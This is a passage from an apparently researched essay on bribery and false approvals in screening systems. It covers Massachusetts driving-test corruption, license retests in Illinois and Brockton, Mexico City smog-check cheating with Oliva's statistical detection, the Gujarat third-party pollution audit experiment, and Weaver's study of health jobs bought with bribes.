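The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, put values on some of the favors in *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Sentenced to Six Years in Prison* (2025): $8,300 for free bottled water, coffee, tea and candy from the water company, more than $10,000 for a new driveway, nearly $2,000 for a snowblower, and $750 for a granite post and mailbox. Other golden applicants, including a firefighter who was a trooper's friend and the brother-in-law of a police officer who had been shot, had only a connection.

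Cederquist sometimes told go-betweens that they, or their bosses, owed him more because an applicant had driven so badly. He was, at least in jest, charging more for worse drivers. But he said this after deciding to pass the applicant, so the higher price could not have persuaded anyone to practice before the test.

In May 2025 a jury convicted Cederquist on 48 counts and acquitted him on nine. Murphy (2025), in *Retired Massachusetts State Police sergeant guilty of extortion, rigging license tests*, reported that the acquittals covered the alleged extortion of the snowblower and the mailbox. The court later ordered him to forfeit $18,300, which matches the value of the water company's goods plus $10,000 for the driveway. His lawyer said after the verdict that he was considering an appeal.

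| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Cederquist | Head of the testing unit | Six years in prison (October 2025) |
| Eric Mathison | Water company driver | One year and one day (September 2025) |
| Calvin Butner | Trooper and examiner | Three months (August 2025) |
| Perry Mendes | Trooper and examiner | One month (August 2025) |
| Scott Camara | Truck-driving school employee | One month (September 2025) |
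| Joel Rogers | Trooper and examiner | Deferred prosecution, with charges dropped if he meets the conditions |

### The cases a prosecutor never sees

A prosecution starts only after somebody notices a scheme, and the number of false approvals found depends on how far investigators pursue it. The indictment described 17 golden applicants, along with troopers and water company drivers in separate conspiracies. At the verdict, the same office's *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Convicted of Bribery and Extortion Conspiracy* (2025) reported that 40 applicants had received false passing scores.

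Those 40 cannot show how many buyers were unqualified. A golden applicant who took the full test and drove well did not need a false score, so his test gave prosecutors little to charge. If golden applicants had been as capable as everyone else, more than two in five would have passed anyway. Prosecutors also do not need to count the tests that the same troopers graded honestly. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the unit's two approval rates.

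### What happened when buyers took the test

Retests provide some of the missing evidence. During Operation Safe Road, Illinois traced suspect commercial licenses by office and examiner and called the drivers back for retesting. Florida also retested drivers, because applicants from Illinois had gone there to use a corrupt private tester and then exchanged their Florida licenses for Illinois ones. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration published the results as they stood in October 2000.

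| Suspect drivers | Number | Kept a commercial license | Got only an ordinary license | Lost the license | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois list, living in Illinois | 1,276 | 612 (48%) | 261 (20%) | 386 (30%) | 17 |
| Illinois list, living elsewhere | 211 | 49 (23%) | 91 (43%) | 62 (29%) | 9 |
| Florida list, living in Florida | 1,214 | 215 (18%) | 205 (17%) | 794 (65%) | 0 |

Of the 1,461 drivers on the Illinois list whose cases were settled, 45% kept a commercial license, close to the pass rate for new applicants in Massachusetts two decades later. The comparison is crude because the states and tests differed, but experienced license holders would likely have done better than beginners if their licenses had been good evidence of driving skill.

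The lists are of suspects, some of whom had probably earned their licenses honestly. Including them would make the buyers look better than they were. On the other hand, a driver could lose a license by not turning up. State policy also affected who kept a license. New Jersey left all 26 of its suspect drivers with commercial licenses, while Pennsylvania revoked the licenses of all 16 drivers it dealt with directly.

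Other Illinois counts look milder. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that about a third of 1,752 drivers failed or refused a retest in Secretary of State Jesse White's first two years. That is close to the share of Illinois residents in the table who lost their licenses, and it may leave out drivers who ended up with only an ordinary license. In an earlier round, Ryan ordered 522 graduates of one driving school to retake just the written test within five days. Memorizing answers in that time is easier than learning to back up a trailer. The magazine reported that 22% did not appear and 11% failed, so about two-thirds seem to have passed.

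The clearest retest involved ordinary car licenses. In Brockton, Massachusetts, the registry found that two examiners had given about 2,100 people passing scores without a road test since April 2018. It gave these drivers ten days to take one. *Thousands were given licenses without road tests in Brockton* (2022) reports that 1,074 took the test in February 2022, and 693 of them, or 65%, failed. Another 838 never came and lost their licenses, and 60 gave theirs up. By early April, another 93 had passed the car test. This brought the share who had passed to only about 23% of the original 2,100, although some had held a license for almost four years.

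Some of these people may not have paid. The television station WHDH reported that some insisted they had already taken the road test. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, announced in *Two Charged with Permit and Driver's License Test Conspiracies at Brockton RMV* that it had charged a driving school owner with paying a Brockton examiner to report false passes. The $17,000 prosecutors sought from the owner is about $8 for each of the 2,100 licenses, which suggests that his payments covered only some of them.

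The retests also lack a comparison group. Many people who earned their licenses honestly might fail a road test at ten days' notice, and without testing some of them, it is hard to say how much of the 65% reflects the missing exam. Federal rules already provided for similar testing by requiring states to check private commercial testers, either by sending an employee to take the test or by retesting a random sample of the drivers those testers had passed. FMCSA's reviewers concluded that Illinois was apparently doing neither.

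### Deaths and crash rates

FMCSA traced at least nine highway deaths, presumably including those of the six Willis children, to drivers who had obtained Illinois licenses illegally. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that at least 10 of 80 suspected buyers that federal prosecutors later named had been in accidents since 1997. In Massachusetts, the registry downgraded 26 commercial drivers after the 2024 indictment and said it knew of no crashes involving them, according to The Independent's *Massachusetts targets 26 commercial drivers in wake of bribery scandal*.

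None of these figures is a crash rate, so they don't show whether drivers with bought licenses crashed more often. Truckers spend far more time on the road than most people, so 10 drivers out of 80 having accidents over several years could be high or ordinary. A count of deaths can also mislead. In March 1999, a truck collided with a passenger train at Bourbonnais, Illinois, killing 11 people, more than the total FMCSA had traced to illegally obtained licenses. The driver had a hardship license, which Illinois law allowed him after the state suspended his regular one for repeated traffic violations.

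FMCSA still concluded that improper testing in Illinois and Florida had made the highways less safe. This is plausible, given how many drivers could not keep a commercial license once they were tested. Measuring the effect would require comparing crashes per mile between drivers who bought their licenses and properly tested drivers with similar experience and routes. Illinois could already identify the suspect drivers, but a list of licenses does not show how many miles each person drove.

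## Smog checks in Mexico City

Mexico City's environment ministry kept the readings from every emission test in the city. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015) used records from 2003 to estimate how many car owners had bribed a technician. Mexico City had no particular suspects, unlike the Massachusetts registry, which already suspected two examiners when it called their drivers back for a road test. An earlier working paper with the same title, Oliva (2012), explains the method and is the source of most of the figures below.

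A surprise retest like Delhi's would have been less useful here. A car's emissions vary between tests, so a failed retest would not prove that someone had faked the first result. Oliva cites a study of Phoenix, Arizona, where about 8% of cars that passed on the first attempt would fail an immediate retest, as would 32% of cars that passed only on the second.

### How a dirty car got a clean result

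Mexico City introduced compulsory smog checks in 1990. Twice a year, owners had two months to take their car to any center in their state and earn a windshield sticker, which police could see from outside. Fines for missing the check ranged from $79 to $325. In 2003 a test cost 175 pesos, about $16. Owners could retest a failed car as often as they liked, and every second attempt was free.

Private companies ran all but three of the 80 centers in the Federal District, the core of the metropolitan area. They had to buy approved equipment and software, accept unannounced inspections and make their camera footage public. A World Bank note first issued in 2001, *Emission Control* (2012), described the program as one of the most highly regarded in a developing country and said the private centers worked well. The next year, undercover newspaper reporters took a car that exceeded the limits to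 seven centers chosen at random. Six passed it for a tip of $5 to $40.

A probe in the tailpipe sent the readings straight to the computer, so technicians could not type in a good result. But they entered the plate number and other details by hand. Mechanics told Oliva that the usual trick was to connect a clean car, often another customer's, and enter the details of the dirty one. The clean car was known as an *auto madrina*, or donor car. The computer then stored a genuine measurement under the wrong plate, because none of the equipment rules ensured that the reading came from the right car.

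### Finding the cheating in the sequence of readings

When a donor car is tested twice in a row, the two sets of readings are nearly identical, even if one is recorded under a small new car and the other under an old truck. Oliva looked for this pattern in four steps.

1. She put the tests from each lane in the order in which they took place, with the readings for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and oxygen.
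2. She predicted each reading from the car's age, make, engine size and mileage, the time of the test, the lane, and the readings in neighboring lanes at about the same time.
3. She checked whether the previous reading in the same lane improved the prediction. In symbols, r(t) = γ·r(t−1) + b·x(t) + error, where r(t) is the current reading, r(t−1) the one before it and x(t) everything in step 2. If every car supplies its own exhaust, γ should be zero. Donor cars make it positive.
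4. She tested all four gases together on a sample of the same size from each center, which gave one verdict per center.

At the usual 5% threshold, 63 of the 80 centers showed evidence of cheating. If all 80 had been honest, chance alone would have produced about four.

The statistical test can miss cheating. If a technician used his own car as the donor for one customer at a time, no matching reading would come just before the false one. Moving the donor car to another lane, or testing honest customers' cars in between, would also hide the pattern. The test would miss other methods of cheating too, such as tampering with the engine.

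It can also find cheating where there was none. For example, two similarly neglected vans from the same company might arrive together and go through the same lane. Oliva's use of neighboring lanes reduces this risk, since cars that arrive together usually spread out across a center. A false alarm would then occur only if staff kept sending similar cars to the same lane, and the cars were similar in ways that age, make and mileage did not capture.

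Three further checks support the result. Oliva shuffled the order of tests within the same center and part of the day, and found more near-matches in the real order than in the shuffled ones. (The working paper's text reports 75 suspect centers by this method, but its appendix reports all 80.) The matches were also stronger between tests a few minutes apart, as one would expect if the same car stayed connected for both. Finally, at the most suspect centers, a car's model year predicted its recorded emissions less well, while air temperature predicted them just as well. One would expect this if another car was tested in its place, because the substitute could be a different model year but would be tested at the same air temperature.

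This evidence does not identify any owner who paid or show how often a center cheated, since a few donor cars a week and a few an hour could both produce a positive result.

### Paying, trying again or repairing the car

To estimate how many owners paid bribes, Oliva modeled the choice of an owner who knows how likely the car is to pass. The owner can bribe the technician and pass for certain, take an honest test and risk having to return, or skip the check and risk a fine. An owner who bribes still has to pay the official fee and make the trip.

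The example below uses a $20 bribe, a $16 fee for each odd-numbered attempt, and $12 per visit for the owner's time, which is within the range Oliva estimated. The chances of passing are invented, except for 75%, which is about the average she predicted.

| Chance of passing an honest test | Pay at once | Test honestly, pay after one failure | Keep testing honestly until the car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
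| 75% | $48 | $36 | $33 |
| 45% | $48 | $46 | $50 |
| 20% | $48 | $54 | $104 |

If q is the chance of failing, the middle strategy costs 28 + 32q on average. The owner spends $28 on the first visit and, after a failure, $12 of time and a $20 bribe on the second. The last column is (28 + 12q)/(1 − q²), which allows for any number of returns. With these numbers, an owner should pay at once if the chance of passing is below about 38%, try one honest test first if it is between about 38% and 53%, and never pay if it is higher.

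Repairing the car is harder to justify. Oliva assumed that a tune-up cost 400 pesos (about $37) per half year and raised the chance of passing to 90%. An owner with that chance would spend about $29 on honest testing, or $66 including the tune-up. With bribes available, no owner needs to spend more than $48, so the repair saves at most $19 in testing costs. Better mileage would recover only a little more, since Oliva assumed a fuel saving of no more than 4%.

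In the model, the technician charged the same price for every car, much as the licensing agents charged nearly the same price to applicants who could not drive. Dirtier cars still cost their owners more, but only up to a limit that was less than the cost of a mechanic.

Oliva had no records of actual bribes, so she inferred them from centers that failed fewer cars than expected. To set the expected rates, she measured how often cars of each type passed at the tenth of centers with the least evidence of cheating. A low failure rate elsewhere could mean either that bribes were small or that owners paid because they valued their time highly. The free second attempt helped her separate the two explanations, because it changed the price of an honest test without changing the bribe. She estimated the bribe at 193 pesos, or $18 (rounded to about $20 in the working paper). The undercover reporters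 had paid similar amounts.

### Who paid, and what the rule still did

Oliva estimated that 9.6% of owners paid bribes. The 2015 abstract refers to car owners in general, but the working paper's model covers only older cars, which could not earn an exemption from the city's one-day-a-week driving ban. Salas (2018) also describes the result as about 10% of old-car owners.

A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. Cars passed 78.6% of tests overall and 75.9% at the low-cheating centers. If everyone who paid passed and everyone else passed at the 75.9% rate, about 11% paid. The true share may be higher, since owners of dirty cars could have avoided the low-cheating centers, making the estimate of the fair pass rate too high. When Oliva used a different set of centers as the benchmark, the estimate rose to 14%.

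About nine in ten owners of older cars did not pay, and an honest test turned away roughly one car in four. The test therefore screened far more than Delhi's official road test, which ignored how people drove. But the owners with most to gain from paying were those whose cars were likely to fail. For a car with a 20% chance of passing, the bribe raised the approval rate to 100%, higher than an average car's rate on a single honest test. Owners of fairly clean cars spent time and money on the test twice a year, while owners of the cars it was meant to catch could get approval for a $20 bribe. The records do not identify who paid, so the conclusion that payers owned the cars likely to fail depends on the model's assumption that owners knew their odds and compared costs.

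Owners could also get a sticker legally, without reducing their car's emissions, by having it retested. Four-fifths of retests took place on the same day as the failure, which left little time for repairs, and Oliva calculated that at most about 2% of retested cars had been to a mechanic. A car with a 45% chance of passing each test has a 70% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

This explains why Oliva's simulated crackdown had disappointing results. Raising the bribe until nobody paid it led only another 0.4% of owners to repair their cars. Most of the others retested their cars and hoped to pass. Skipping the check was also tempting, since owners behaved as if the $79 fine were only about $48, perhaps because they expected to avoid it.

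A tougher package charged for every retest, more than doubled the minimum fine and pushed the bribe up to 700 pesos. About 4% of owners then chose repairs. In the working paper, this cut emissions by 1,443 tons a year, about as much as the city's traffic emits in half a day, and saved around four lives, which Oliva valued at $1.5 million. Owners paid an extra $3.7 million. The published article gives a larger reduction of 3,708 tons but still describes the cost to owners as high.

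Excluding the $2.2 million in fees that owners paid to the centers, their cost was $1.5 million, mostly lost time, which is about the same as the health benefit. However, the working paper reports benefits per year, but its conclusion states costs per six-month cycle. If the costs are per cycle, the annual cost is twice as high.

### Tighter rules and later cases

In March 2016, Mexico City had its first air quality alert in 13 years, and the federal government blamed corrupt test centers for keeping polluting cars on the road. AFP's *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) reported that from July 1 inspectors would have to read emissions from the car's onboard computer, which makes it harder to substitute another car's exhaust. But only cars made after 2006, about two-thirds of the cars in the capital, had these computers. Older cars, which are the most likely to fail, stayed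 on the tailpipe test, with a new central system to monitor for manipulation.

The city has since made it easier to punish technicians and centers. In May 2025 the Tribunal de Justicia Administrativa de la Ciudad de México ruled in *Tesis de Jurisprudencia 25 de la Época Sexta* (2025) that technicians cannot get a court to suspend the seizure of their credentials during an environmental case. A year later, the Gobierno de la Ciudad de México's *Decreto por el que se expide el Reglamento de la Ley Ambiental* (2026) listed the use of gas from anything but the engine under test as a serious violation. Officials may present their own cars for testing, much as the reporters did in 2002. If they stop a visibly smoking car with a valid sticker, they must refer the center that issued the sticker for investigation.

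The decree also requires "microanalysis", a statistical evaluation of each center's test records, and lets the city revoke the license of a center that falls short. This resembles Oliva's method. How useful it is will depend on the indicators, which the decree leaves to an operating manual. Technicians could easily evade a check for matching readings in the same lane if they learned to alternate donor cars, so the city would do better to combine several indicators.

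Not all recent enforcement cases involve bribery. *Sedema clausura área de impresión de verificentro en Azcapotzalco* (Díaz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the city closed one center's printing area after inspectors found results on the wrong kinds of certificate. *Combaten corrupción en verificentros del Estado de México* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported in July that authorities in the neighboring State of Mexico had closed 7% of centers for breaching the standard.

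The following month, prosecutors in that state accused the officials who supervised the centers. *Red de extorsión a verificentros del Edomex* (Cruz, 2026) reports their allegation that a senior environment official had demanded 200,000 pesos a month from each center since late 2023, whether or not its papers were in order. Some owners agreed to pay between 30,000 and 100,000. A judge has ordered proceedings against two men, one for aggravated extortion and the other for abuse of authority. If the allegation is true, permission to run a test center was itself for sale, at a price unrelated to how honestly the center tested cars. In *El caso de los verificentros bomba para Morena y el Verde*, the columnist de Mauléon (2026) wrote that owners complained only after almost three years, when officials began to demand back payments.

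A center can also pass dirty cars without taking a bribe, to attract customers. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may serve each area. When a competitor entered, the pass rate for smog checks at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the share of cars they rejected by about half. The rise began at least six months before the new station opened, which suggests firms were building a reputation for leniency. Fine-particle pollution nearby increased by about 20%. The stations had much the same conflict of interest as auditors whom factories choose and pay.

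Barahona and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a system of one station operator per area, vehicle emissions in Santiago were 31.3% higher under the existing competition and would have been 55.5% higher with no smog checks. By that estimate, the compromised inspections still achieved about 44% of the reduction that single operators could have delivered.

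## Pollution audits in Gujarat

Chile's test stations competed for car owners by passing more cars. Private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat competed similarly for factories, which chose and paid them. In 2009, four economists changed this arrangement for about half of the eligible plants in two regions and had other experts repeat some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared false approvals under the old and new systems.

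### A market in favorable reports

In 1995 farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ruled in 1996 that plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

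The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and it could close plants that broke pollution limits or cut off their water and electricity. About 10% of the plants lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to want a report showing compliance.

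But the auditor's next contract depended on the plant, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. In a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016), a board official recalls a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, "but we had no proof". The board gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did not act on them.

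The fees suggest that many auditors skipped at least some of the tests. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as Rs10,000 to Rs15,000, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment reported an average of Rs24,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about Rs40,000, including some Rs26,000 for travel, sampling and laboratory analysis. An auditor who skipped all three would have spent around Rs14,000, which is within the range of the cheapest quotes. However, the estimate relies on the board's own sampling charges, and some auditors may have found cheaper laboratories, so a low fee doesn't prove that a particular auditor took no samples.

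### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the usual one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a fixed Rs45,000 from a common pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, using the same methods at the same places. Half of these retests, which the study calls backchecks, took place within 10 days of the audit. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

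In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the retests. The more accurate half of auditors got Rs52,500 per audit, the next quarter Rs40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs35,000. Average pay stayed at Rs45,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also retested a sample of plants audited under the usual system. The researchers had not warned these plants' auditors about possible retests, and the results did not affect the auditors' pay. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, as with a single failed car retest in Mexico City. But across the study's 1,118 pairs of readings, honest differences should largely cancel out.

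### How many readings were false

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, across eight air and water pollutants. The figures for the new system are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit according to retests | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, or net false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

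The gap shrank by 23 percentage points, or 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not file, the estimate fell to 19 points.

The 29-point gap understates how often auditors passed readings over the limit under the usual system, because it is a share of all readings, including clean ones that nobody needed to falsify. Retests found that 44% of readings under that system were over the limit, so auditors must have passed at least 65% of these. Under the new system, the minimum was about 14%. These are minimums because they assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. On the same assumption, the ratio of the two approval rates, p1/p2, was at most about 1.5 under the usual system and 7 under the new one.

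The results for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, were worse. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the retests found that 59% were. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of the violations.

Even honest auditors could have produced part of the gap under the usual system, because they arranged their visits in advance. A plant could have run its pollution controls properly on audit day and neglected them when the retesters arrived unannounced. But auditors under the new system also made appointments, so this cannot easily explain why the gap shrank.

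Better auditors do not explain the difference either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one. The same firms were more honest when they expected retests and could not be dismissed by the plant.

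### Why the readings stopped just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the usual system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 112.5 and 150 milligrams, compared with only 19% of the retest readings.

The retests count against two innocent explanations for this bunching, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply or that a friendly regulator set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the retests would have clustered below the limit too, but they were widely spread and more than half were above it.

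The auditors' readings were packed into a narrower band than the true ones, with the top of the band at the legal limit, because the auditors were writing down numbers that would get the plants approved. Careless measurement would not have produced this pattern. Hurried sampling would have scattered the readings more widely and put some clean plants over the limit, and an instrument that always read low would have shifted all the readings down together.

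Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the retesters found, so some clean plants got a worse figure than they should have. Duflo and colleagues suggest that properly measuring and documenting a very low reading cost money, while a figure just under the limit was a cheap default. It was also less likely to attract attention than a spotless result. Because the cleanest and dirtiest plants could file nearly the same number, the board could not tell them apart. Many of the Gujarat figures may never have come from an instrument, whereas the computer in Mexico City stored a real measurement, though of the wrong car.

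The new system reduced the bunching but did not end it. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the retests. At some plants, they still seem to have adjusted or invented the figures, even though they knew someone might repeat the measurement.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves, including those that had not filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the reduction could have been very small or fairly large. The estimated reduction was 0.30 for water pollution, though this was less certain, and 0.05 for air pollution, which could easily be chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*,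 a case study from the economists' own research network, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

A few very dirty plants account for much of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution, but few of them by enough to comply. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters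 to these penalties.

The researchers ran a parallel trial of extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their report to the study's funder, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), says that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The preliminary estimate was a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations. Given the uncertainty in both trials, this does not show that honest audits worked better than extra inspections.

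Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of the new audit system at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of the cost of reducing pollution includes only equipment.

### A conflict of interest, without proof of bribes

The researchers documented a conflict of interest: a plant that disliked its auditor's findings could hire someone else. The audit fee was lawful, and the researchers did not show that any false report involved a bribe. The article nonetheless describes the usual system as "largely corrupted", and the report to the funder says that firms "can buy a favourable report".

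The study is good evidence of how badly screening can fail when approvers gain by saying yes, but weaker evidence on how to stop bribery. When auditors are randomly assigned and paid from a common pool, they no longer legally depend on the plant for work or pay, but the plant can still offer a bribe once it knows who its auditor is. Delhi's driving examiners were public officials, not hired by applicants, yet they still ignored how people drove.

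Retests work more directly against bribes, because an auditor who risks being caught will want more money for a false report. Plants under the new system could still have tried to bribe their assigned auditors, but false reports fell by about four-fifths, so either such offers were rare or most auditors refused them. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that retesters might eventually collude with the auditors.

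J-PAL, in its summary of the study, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, considers it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. The original article is more cautious, noting, for example, that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments might have to last longer than a year.

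### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, pooled pay and retests together. Measuring the effect of each would have required separate groups of plants with different combinations, and 473 plants were too few for that.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without retests, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with retests. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the samples.

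Higher pay alone is the least likely explanation. The new fee was about Rs21,000 above the usual one, but taking a full set of measurements cost about Rs26,000 more than taking none. An auditor who faced no consequences for a false report would have earned more by continuing to invent the numbers.

The bonus probably made auditors more honest. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump, and the plants under the new system are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier. But the bonus started at the same time for all of them, so something else that changed for them then may have caused the jump. The bonus also can't explain the new system's whole effect, because auditors were already reporting higher pollution at these plants in the first year.

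There is also tentative evidence that the retests themselves improved reporting. When the colleges began visiting plants under the usual system, auditors whose work they had recently checked started to report more accurately at other plants under that system. The plants still paid these auditors, who had apparently realized that someone might check their work.

### Gujarat's 2015 reform

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and retests in 2012. Because the audits existed under a court order, the changes also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015. The new rules date from January 23, 2015, according to 3ie. From March, a computer system assigned auditors automatically so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice, according to J-PAL's case study. The board was still using random assignment in April 2020, when Simpliance's *Gujarat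 Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) summarized the board's instructions for the coming year.

The board did not introduce the retests. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing the audit reports on their own instead of hiring academics to repeat the measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie received no explanation but suspected a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

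Gujarat therefore adopted a different package from the one the researchers had tested. The experiment could not separate the effects of each part of the package, so it cannot show how much of the 81% fall in false reports would remain without retests.

India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries and other industrial plants. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 CAG review, found that only six of the reports calculated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those got them wrong. Air readings in the audit reports did not match the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors that some plants had installed. CAG did not say whether the auditors' figures were too low, and readings from different days will differ anyway, so the mismatch is much weaker evidence than a retest.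 The board did not publish the reports, so the public could not check the figures.

CAG also found that the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, even though the board was supervising a growing number of plants. The cuts would have made it harder for the board to start retesting.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's scheme but, as of 2019, had not changed their rules. Turkey did change how it assigns building inspectors that year. In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that also provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could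 undermine the auditors' credibility. By June 2026, the environment minister was promoting the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

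## Health jobs sold to the highest bidder

The strongest evidence that a bought approval can still screen comes from *Jobs for Sale* (Weaver, 2021), a study of the health service in one developing country. Officials there sold supervisor posts for bribes that averaged 17 months of salary, yet Weaver found that the buyers were comparable in observable quality to the people a merit-based system would have chosen. Gujarat's auditors and Delhi's licensing officials also gained by granting approvals, but they approved plants and drivers that fell short of the standard.

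The supervisors oversaw community health workers, women who earn a fee for each service, such as bringing expectant mothers to a hospital to give birth or checking on newborns. A supervisor typically managed 15 to 25 workers and came from the same local group. The main data cover 986 health workers, about a third of whom applied for promotion.

### How Weaver learned what people had offered

Weaver's team interviewed the health workers about a month before the new supervisors started and again six months after. According to Weaver's *Online Appendix for Jobs for Sale*, the surveyors were women, most of whom had experience with this group. They met each worker at a convenient place and paid her one and a half times her average daily earnings. They contacted 96% of the workers on their list and surveyed 92% of those.

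The interviews documented 189 bribe offers, 124 of them from applicants who did not get the post. The losing offers are needed to tell whether officials sold to the highest bidder.

The data are incomplete because some losing applicants refused to discuss bribes or said they had offered none. In many groups, the winner's colleagues supplied the figure for her bribe. Losing applicants who reported no offer were somewhat poorer than those who reported one, so they are unlikely to have been hiding larger offers. The results held when Weaver filled in the missing offers with estimates.

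### Bidding for a post

A Center for Global Development summary of an earlier draft of the study describes the posts as being allocated as if through a first-price sealed-bid auction. In such an auction, each bidder makes an offer without seeing the other offers, the highest bidder wins and pays what she offered, and the losers pay nothing. There was no formal bidding procedure, so the evidence for this description is the pattern of offers.

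Applicants who offered larger bribes usually got the job. Weaver compared each winner with the losing applicants from the same group, and bribe size alone identified the winner in 82% of the pairs. Adding education and political connections raised the share to 88%.

Offers also rose with the competition. They averaged nearly four months of salary more in large groups of applicants than in small ones, and about four months more in the wealthiest groups than in the poorest. If officials had picked the best candidate first and then charged her for the job, the number of rivals should not have affected the price. An official could have threatened to hire a rival to make her pay more, but as Weaver points out, that threat works only if the official is willing to reject a better candidate for money.

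Officials also considered political connections and education. Weaver estimates that they valued a political connection as much as an extra 4.7 months' salary in bribes, and each extra year of education as much as 1.6 months' salary. A candidate with three more years of schooling could therefore win while offering almost five months' salary less. The weight on education is less certain than the weight on bribes, because in the groups where the winner reported her own bribe, the estimated effect of education was smaller and could be due to chance.

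### Measuring a good supervisor

To compare the winners with women who never got the job, Weaver needed a measure of quality that he could calculate for both. He first recorded how much services improved among each supervisor's health workers over 20 months. He then took 28 characteristics, including education, memory, health knowledge, personality, generosity and past work, and applied LASSO, a statistical method that drops those that add little to a prediction. He combined the remaining characteristics into an index of how well a woman was likely to perform as a supervisor.

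Health workers whose supervisor scored one standard deviation higher on the index improved more. After 20 months, each brought in about 0.16 more hospital births a month, from a starting average of 2.6. The share of newborns they checked rose by 11 percentage points more, from a starting level of 78%.

Weaver found no sign that the groups joined by high-scoring supervisors were already improving in the six months before those supervisors started. Supervisors could have tampered with the service records, but they had no financial reason to because their pay was fixed. The records also agreed with separate ratings by people who oversaw the program and had no part in the hiring.

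Pay data from before the hiring, available for a quarter of the region, also suggest that the future supervisors were good at their previous jobs. Health workers' earnings depended on the services they delivered, and the future supervisors had earned 28% more than the unsuccessful applicants.

### Against an exam and the official rules

Weaver worked out who would have won each post under two other systems. One gave the job to the applicant who scored highest on a test of health knowledge. The other followed the government's official hiring rules, which rewarded past performance as a health worker. He then compared the average index score under each system with the score that the best possible choices would have produced.

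| How the supervisor is chosen | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Actual hiring, mainly by bribe | 90.6% |
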